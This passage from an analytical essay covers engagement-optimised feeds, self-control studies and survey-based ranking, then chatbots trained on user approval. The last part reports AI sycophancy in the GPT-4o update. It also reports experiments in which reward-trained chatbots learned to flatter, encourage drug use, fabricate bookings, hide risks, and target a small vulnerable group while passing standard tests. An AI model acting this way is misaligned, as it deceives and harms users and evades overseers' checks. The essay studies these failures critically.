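Survey answers are too scarce to score every video, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn what kind of content a company has and therefore how far it can trust its engagement figures.

Suppose the companies behind the two apps with identical sessions each ask some users after a session how worthwhile it was. On the app with the longer span, the ratings rise as sessions get longer. On the more moreish app, they rise up to sessions of three or four videos and then fall, and sessions of more than ten leave users worse off overall. A few hundred honest answers might therefore be enough to tell the apps apart, which no amount of viewing data could do. A company could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the first example at p = 0.8, they would say five videos, but the viewing records would show nine.

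The number of users is also informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In the first example, anyone whose outside option is worth less than 2 per video opens the app at p = 0, but at p = 0.8 only people whose outside option is worth less than about 1.1 do. If some users leave while those who remain stay longer, moreishness is a likely cause. A company that reports only the average session length of its active users would miss this.

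A company can also test whether its content is moreish by changing the design. Kleinberg and colleagues model a suggested break as an item with low value and low moreishness that barely reduces the user's interest in the content. Suppose breaks replace one item in ten. In the first example at p = 0.8, the user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9, and she watches about seven videos instead of nine. At p = 0, the breaks only waste her time, and her utility falls from 5 to about 4.4. A sharp drop in viewing after a company adds breaks is therefore evidence that its content is moreish. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

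Offering more choice can also leave users worse off. With more thumbnails on the screen, a user is more likely to find something good, but also more likely to see one that hooks her. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of hooking her, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. In most cases that Kleinberg and colleagues examine, the number of options that maximises engagement is at least as large as the number that is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it is smaller.

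Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar idea to individual items. They assume that an item's enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, counts for more when she rates it than when she chooses it, and that its temptation counts for less. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in her choices and 0.7 in her ratings, with temptation making up the rest. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.8 when she chooses and 6.2 when she rates. A crime show with enrichment 4 and temptation 8 scores 6.8 when she chooses and 5.2 when she rates. She picks the crime show but rates the documentary higher. A company that knew the weights could calculate each item's enrichment and temptation from its two scores.

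The system still shouldn't recommend only documentaries. If her alternative is a social media feed with enrichment 1 and temptation 6, the feed scores 4.5, so she would skip the documentary and scroll, getting 1 unit of enrichment instead of the 4 she would have got from the crime show. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues' method did better than its rivals in simulations and on a public set of film ratings, but it depends on the assumption that people are more thoughtful when they rate than when they choose.

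### Do people really use these products more than they want to?

All of this assumes that people have a self-control problem with digital media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested that assumption in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Participants installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

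A randomly chosen group could use the app to set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't immediately override them. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without the tool, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is better evidence of a self-control problem than viewing records could be, because someone who watches only as much as she wants has little reason to pay for a tool that stops her.

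A separate random draw selected some participants to earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps less in one period made people want them less in the next.

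They then combined the two results in an economic model. Extra use today strengthens tomorrow's habit, so the long-run effect of poor self-control is larger than the 22 minutes the limits saved. They estimate that without self-control problems, participants would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade.

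The experiment also warrants caution because it took place early in the pandemic, the participants were volunteers, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Simply putting the tool in a settings menu would probably have achieved less. However, when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

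People also vary widely around the 31% average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. That works out at less than 30 cents for each excess hour. By comparison, they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, though these sums may be misleading if people join only because others have.

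On these figures, people overuse social media but are a long way from the point where it gives them nothing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an unwanted video is worth nothing and the user loses the full value of whatever they would have done instead, but in Allcott and colleagues' model, an hour beyond what someone would have chosen in advance is usually only a little worse than the alternative. The alternative may not be very good, either. Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin* describes research in which students who temporarily gave up social media spent much more time on video games and online shopping.

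No other team seems to have repeated Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four failed attempts to reproduce the benefits of limiting social media found in an earlier study. Those attempts tested a different question, whether people feel better when they use social media less.

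The closest later test is the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), a field experiment with 269 teenagers. For one group, an app imposed a six-second wait whenever they opened social media. Their daily use fell by 36% from its level in the previous two weeks, and they opened the apps 59% less often. They reported being as satisfied with social media as before, which is some evidence that they didn't stay away only because they hated waiting. The drop in openings also suggests that the impulsive self controls more than Kleinberg and colleagues assume. In their model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, but a six-second wait would hardly deter someone who had deliberately chosen to visit.

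The teenagers' average session also became 40% longer, presumably because the wait prevented many brief checks. A company that judged the change by session length would have concluded that the wait made its product more engaging.

### Estimating value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and other Meta researchers (2024) propose looking at when people come back instead of how long they stay. They start from the intuition that a session that merely left someone wanting more may bring them back within hours, but a useful one will keep bringing them back for much longer.

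They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits, and the rate at which a user returns is:

Rate = μ + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁exp(−β₁t) + a₂β₂exp(−β₂t)

In this formula, μ is her background rate of visits and t is the time since a given past visit. The number a₁ is larger when the content of that visit was moreish, and a₂ is larger when it was useful to her. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is greater. In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, less than 2% of the impulsive pull remains after one day, but 37% of the pull from usefulness does.

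The system can estimate the effects of moreishness and usefulness separately by seeing which kinds of content bring a user back briefly and which bring her back for longer. It can then rank content by usefulness alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimates approach the true values as data accumulates. In their simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by engagement lost nearly half of it when moreish and useful content differed even slightly.

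But the simulated users came from the paper's own model, so the results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, whereas real feeds constantly respond to past visits. The method also fails if the two effects fade at the same speed, because the system can't tell them apart.

Allcott and colleagues' results raise doubts about the assumption that impulsive use fades quickly. Their participants were still using the apps less in the second three-week period after the payments ended, so the habits that sustain unwanted use can evidently last for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues' method relies on return visits, so it could count a stubborn habit as lasting value. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, but cite other research that finds a positive correlation between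 usefulness and long-term retention. They expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement even if their model is only roughly right. That is plausible for a news reader who stops opening a site full of clickbait, but less so for someone who checks her phone as soon as she wakes up.

Return visits could also become a bad target. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could increase its number of daily users by making every session leave them with an urge to start another.

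### What changes when the user and the feed can change

For simplicity, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every video comes from the same pool, whatever the user has just watched. A real feed learns which videos hook her and shows her more of them, so p may rise over an evening or a month. They also assume that the user doesn't change, although Allcott and colleagues found that use builds habits. Both assumptions probably make the model overestimate how much control she keeps.

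In the model, she also never does worse than by staying away, but only because she can predict how much she will gain from a visit. Allcott and colleagues' participants underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. A similar error could matter a great deal when she is close to quitting. Suppose that in the first example p is 0.85 but she believes it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 1 and keeps opening the app, but her average utility is about −0.7, so she is worse off than if the app didn't exist.

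Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so what her impulsive self enjoys counts only if her deliberate self values it too. But a person may have no consistent inner self to consult, as Infante and colleagues argue. The time limits raise the same problem, because someone who sets a strict limit in the morning may have good reason to regret it that night. Some of Allcott and colleagues' participants could extend their limits after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. If temptation passes quickly, a person who still wants to continue after the wait is probably making a considered choice, even if it differs from her choice that morning.

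## Do social media feeds improve when they follow what users say they want?

A platform that can't tell from engagement whether people value its feed could ask them and rank posts by their answers. That would change little if feeds already showed people what they say they want. A feed might be full of angry posts because its user follows angry accounts, so researchers have to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' own choices.

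### How far feeds depart from what users say

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Their 806 American participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed.

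Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and reported how the tweet made them feel about their political opponents. The table gives the average differences between the two sets, measured in standard deviations.

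| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

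If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets, and the average political tweet it chose would be more welcome than about 43% of the chronological political tweets.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as a guide. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen in a chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. From that result, the company could have concluded that the algorithm served users well, even though users would have preferred different political tweets.

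The audit may understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm also affects whom people follow, and writers may learn to post whatever it promotes. Both effects would make the chronological feed more like the algorithmic one. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. People who feel worse about their political opponents after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. When Andrew Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram, they found no significant effect on people's hostility to the other party over periods of two weeks to three months.

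In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with what users said about their general values. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmically selected "For You" feed.

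Researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.30 in both parties for posts from the accounts people followed. It was −0.15 for the posts the algorithm chose from among those.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
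| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a repeat of the study, the figure for the algorithm was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore looks fairly solid, but the algorithm's choices were almost unrelated to Republicans' values.

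These correlations are small, and a person's values don't determine what she wants to read. Someone who cares about other people may want to see a post defending a cruel policy to learn what its supporters think. Milli and colleagues asked users directly about each tweet, which is better evidence of what people want in a feed, and the answers slightly favoured the algorithm outside politics. Epstein and colleagues' results are more useful for understanding how a mismatch could arise.

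### Replying is not asking for more

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts that offend them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would have carried about two thirds of the total weight if all other engagement had been likes. A user who argues with a post she hates could then see more posts like it and argue with those too.

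But the evidence for this cycle is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The posts with the most engagement across the platform also tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so the algorithm could have learned the party difference from everyone's behaviour rather than from Democrats' replies in particular. Epstein and colleagues say that testing their explanation would require an experiment.

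X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has given a similar explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he agreed that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts. He said that in July 2026 X began giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, a platform can remove much of the mismatch without asking users anything, by treating replies to friends as different evidence from replies to strangers.

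But a platform has to know which actions it is misreading before it can correct its mistakes. Even a like can be misread. One of the young adults in Kim and colleagues' study of news feeds liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a flood of similar posts they didn't want. Asking users what they want to see would at least show the company which actions to check.

### What happens when a feed follows the answers

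Milli and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a third feed. Each participant had rated about 20 tweets. A tweet scored 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. The researchers put the ten highest-scoring tweets in her feed, and they broke ties at random. Someone who said yes to eight tweets, was indifferent to six and said no to the rest would get the eight she wanted and two of the six.

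Tweets in the feed based on what users said they wanted expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants' feelings about the two political sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

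The feed therefore became more pleasant, partly by showing users more tweets they agreed with. Each user's answers leave out other people's interest in how citizens with different views learn about each other. Some people may still see no problem, since the tweets are for the reader and she has said what she wants.

The bias towards one's own side also complicates a theory popular among critics of engagement, that people's unwanted choices are impulsive and their stated preferences are better considered. Amanda Agan and colleagues had found on Facebook that ranking by engagement showed people more content from others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for politics. People may avoid their political opponents deliberately, in which case asking them to think more carefully wouldn't necessarily make their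 feeds more varied.

The small pool of tweets makes the result less certain. Twitter had selected about half of them because it expected them to provoke engagement, and participants may have rejected their opponents' tweets because so many were hostile. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from could perhaps find civil ones from opponents that participants would accept. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. In the example above, this rule would affect only which two of the six tweets filled the last places, so it need not override anything the reader said she wanted.

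Kim and colleagues found less reason to worry about agreeable feeds, but their evidence is weaker. They gave people aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and respond as they normally would. Participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among the kinds of content they would want in an ideal feed. They had engaged with reliable and unreliable sources about equally, but gave significantly more coins to reliable ones. Coins are a good way to ask about preferences because people have to choose between kinds of content instead of approving all of them.

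In later interviews, 20 of these people each arranged a feed from a fixed set of 15 news posts. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by total engagement. They resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

But the participants made these feeds for an imaginary person, such as a young activist or a young conservative, and nobody had to use the feeds afterwards. Kim and colleagues chose this design so that participants would be less tempted to give answers that made them look good, and it may well have worked. It also meant that participants were deciding what someone else ought to read, and people often recommend more balanced reading to others than they choose for themselves. The study can't show how common a gap between coins and behaviour is, because the researchers had left out the four people whose coins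 and behaviour agreed.

### Predicting the answers to surveys

Because a platform can't ask users about every post, it asks a small sample of them about a few posts each, trains a model to predict the answers, and uses the predictions for everyone else. In 2024, Tom Cunningham and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop on this practice with 18 experts from seven large platforms. As Milli and colleagues summarise them, the experts agreed that many platforms already predicted answers to surveys about individual posts and used the predictions in ranking, though ranking still relied mainly on engagement. Posts that scored well in surveys also tended to do well on measures of content quality, and using the surveys could make people more likely to keep using the platform.

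*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this for a large video feed. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team asked users in 18 countries one of three questions immediately after a video. Some users rated how closely the video matched their interests, some answered "Was this video worth your time?", and others said how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers.

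The team then tested how much each answer helped predict whether the person would come back the next day. A model that used only behaviour and background information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, a large gain for one question about one video. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

Having chosen the question about returning, the team trained a second model to estimate p, the probability that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. The ranking system used it as follows:

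- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α to the video's score
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score unchanged

With β = 0.5, for example, a video with p = 0.18 would lose 0.1 points. The thresholds allow for the model's mistakes. It is right about roughly 80% of the videos it boosts but only 60% of those it demotes, so it demotes some videos that users would have said they wanted to come back for.

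In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking increased sessions per user by 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.056%, so the effect could be close to zero. Other changes were larger. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.4%, other negative feedback by 1.5%, and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. People also skipped fewer videos and liked more of them.

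Bakhshi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a company can both serve users and grow. The decline in complaints supports them, because people who report a video or ask for fewer like it show fairly clearly what they don't want. It is less clear that the survey measures what they want.

Someone who finishes a crime show at midnight can truthfully say that she is very likely to come back and that the show was barely worth her time. The first answer predicts her behaviour, while the second evaluates it. A company that keeps whichever survey question best predicts whether users return is optimizing for retention and using the answers as a proxy. "Worth your time" was not kept because it failed to predict next-day visits. That doesn't make it a worse measure of what people want, since we would expect the same result if people often return to things they don't think are worth their time.

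Bakhshi and colleagues compared users' average answers to the two questions within types of content and report a fairly strong correlation of 0.63, although the confidence interval printed beside it, 0.71 to 0.75, doesn't contain that figure. The correlation was stronger for educational and motivational videos than for those about celebrities, technology and fashion. This suggests that a plan to return is a reasonable stand-in for value when people come to learn something, but less so when they come to be entertained.

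The difference matters more if more return visits come from the lasting habits that Allcott and colleagues found, since users who know their own habits will predict those visits correctly. The A/B test can't show how much it matters, because it measured return visits, engagement and complaints but not whether people thought their time was better spent. A more informative experiment would rank one group's videos by predicted answers about returning and another's by predicted answers about worth, then ask both groups both questions.

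Companies have an obvious reason not to run the second version, since people might consider it worthwhile and still use it less. Any drop in use may be smaller than companies fear. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others on X, in which moving hostile political posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

### Describing a feed in advance

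When a company surveys users about individual posts, it still has to work out what they want in general. Users could instead describe their wants directly, for instance by choosing topics when they sign up. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) tested how well such choices match behaviour, using six months of records from a mobile news app. For 77% of the 698 users with both stated interests and recorded clicks, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests.

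That is less impressive than it sounds, because most people read a few popular categories. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, so that each person had someone else's, the figure was still 62%. He also compared each user's chosen interests with her three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. A user who chose politics, economics and science but mostly clicked on politics, sport and celebrities would score 1 out of 5, or 0.2, which was the median. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

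A feed restricted to chosen topics would therefore leave out much of what people open. Some of this gap comes from sparse records, since the average rose to 0.31 for users with at least ten clicks. Some probably comes from the app, because 65% of clicks came from its headline sections, where a big story can attract people who wouldn't have listed its topic. Park also can't tell whether the clicks outside people's stated interests were distractions or welcome discoveries. Either way, a list of topics is a poor guide to which stories a person wants on a particular day.

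Values might describe a feed better than topics, because they apply to posts on any subject. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets people rank their X feeds by the same 19 values Epstein and colleagues studied. A user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. A post about a job promotion that scores 0 for caring and 6 for achievement gets −3 and goes to the bottom of the feed.

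In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared X's own feed with versions ranked by each of their top values, without being told which was which. They correctly identified the feed ranked by their values 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was about 90% for caring but no better than chance for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people.

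In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time when they had changed one value and about 62% of the time when they had changed more. Most people care about more than one value, so this is a problem for the method. Users who can barely recognise the feed they asked for will struggle to correct it if it isn't what they meant.

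People can also recognise a feed without preferring it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reasonably treat recognition as a necessary first step, but neither experiment shows that people were happier with the new feeds or would keep using them. The researchers also report that the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with a correlation of 0.06, and conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion, because sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero.

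Ranking a feed by values could also show people even more content they agree with. In Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein says that re-ranking by stated values might do little more than echo people's tastes. He told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matched a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people do care about seeing a variety of views. None of the 19 values quite captures that wish. Tolerance probably comes closest, but a post praising tolerance may not show readers a view they disagree with.

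### Asking while people scroll

Topic lists and value sliders also depend on users to come back and update them, which few do. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tries to solve this by asking people about their preferences while they watch. Its browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, lets a viewer say in plain words what she wants to see more of and what she wants to avoid. When it is unclear whether a video fits her description, the extension asks her about it and revises the description. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest that she avoid them. It also periodically summarises what she has been watching.

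Compass then changes the feed in two ways. It simulates engagement with the videos she says she wants, so that YouTube's algorithm learns to recommend more of them, and it inserts and removes videos directly. The simulation is an awkward workaround, needed because the platform's recommendations depend more on what users do than on what they say. But it lets someone outside the company test what happens when a feed follows what users say they want.

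For ten days, 15 people used either Compass or a version that did these things only when asked. Those with Compass refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other group made about one refinement in total, an average of 0.14 each. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with Compass, compared with 20% and 21% without it. The two groups found the systems about equally easy to use, and their feeds were about equally varied.

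With so few participants, one or two unusual people could have changed these percentages considerably. The difference in refinements is too large to dismiss as easily, and it suggests that earlier tools failed partly because people forgot about them. The viewing times are also encouraging, because with Compass the videos people wanted took up a larger share of their viewing time than of the feed. If people had asked for worthy videos and then skipped them, that share would have been smaller than the share of the feed.

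Barua and colleagues call the preferences this process produces reflective, because users consider their goals and compare them with what they have been watching. But a prompt between two short videos gives users little time for careful thought, and Compass suggests some of the preferences itself. A viewer who accepts its suggestion to avoid video games may have realised that she was wasting her evenings, or she may have tapped the button just to get back to the videos.

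## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' approval?

Training a chatbot on people's ratings changes what it tells them, because a chatbot writes its own replies, while a feed can only reorder what other people have written. The best-known risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

### From ratings to rewards

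OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the company updates the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

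Many of these judgements have come from paid raters. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company then trains a preference model, which gives each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices. It usually uses the noisy-choice model from inverse reinforcement learning, with β set to 1. If raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 73% of the time, the flattering reply therefore gets a score 1 point higher. The score doesn't show whether raters found the flattering reply clearer, more accurate or closer to their own opinions, so training rewards all of these alike.

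Companies can also train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observe that this feedback is free, suits a company that wants satisfied users, and may help a chatbot adapt to each person. It also gives the chatbot more to exploit, because the chatbot has everything the user has just typed, whereas it usually has no information about a paid rater.

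Users' immediate approval of a reply is a poor measure of whether it benefits them, partly because people like to have their views confirmed. They also rate a reply before they see its consequences, so they can approve of advice to quit a job and regret taking it a year later. They often can't see what the chatbot did, such as whether it really booked a flight. Williams and colleagues add that a few users may reward harmful replies on purpose.

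Ratings also don't distinguish comfort from agreement. A woman who writes that her sister has betrayed her may need sympathy and may give a thumbs-up to a reply that offers it. If the reply also accepts her account of her sister, the thumbs-up rewards that too. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that models trained on such ratings learn to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing.

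### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

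In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones that made more use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

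OpenAI gave no weights in either account, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Now suppose two changes each shift a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to approval.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
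|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| One fifth (either change alone) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Two fifths (both changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that training still favoured candour. Together, the two changes make training favour flattery, even though both replies stay the same.

OpenAI's tests before the release covered mathematics, coding, safety, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could influence the release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

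The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied largely on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If training has made a model better at winning thumbs-up ratings, a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement even if the advice has got worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' video company faces a similar difficulty when it uses session length to judge a more moreish app.

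OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also give a thumbs-down to an honest report of bad news.

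### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had tested what happens when approval is the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and generated their ratings. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and the process started again. They used four settings:

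| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed | Good news, since they couldn't see the failure | Report a booking that didn't exist, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Replies in the rest of a conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more of them tried it |
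| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models developed it too, including the largest, which was more than three times the size of the Llama model. In the advice setting, the chatbot scored better by changing what users decided to do, an example of an influence incentive.

Most real people who ask for help with a drug problem would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mix of users, only some of whom would. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This may be because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval. If each user's rating depended only on whether the chatbot encouraged or cautioned them,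 cautioning everyone would please 98 users in 100, encouraging everyone would please two, and only a chatbot that told the groups apart could please all 100.

The descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. But the researchers got similar results without these hints, as long as something in the users' backgrounds distinguished them.

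A model that misbehaves with one user in 50 is hard to catch. When 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training. Its scores often didn't change even when all the users rewarded such replies. The tests contained general questions, and the model had learned to misbehave only in response to particular cues.

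Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The model did better on the standard tests, which could have misled a company that relied on them. They also had a second language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot only switched from inventing bookings to asking users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which the filter had more trouble detecting as harmful.

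The experiment shows that a simple training method can produce these strategies when ratings reward them, but it doesn't show how often real ratings reward them. Language models supplied all the feedback, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Companies also combine approval with other signals, as OpenAI did. The 2% result is the most relevant to real products because it requires only a small minority of users to give high ratings to these strategies.

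### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

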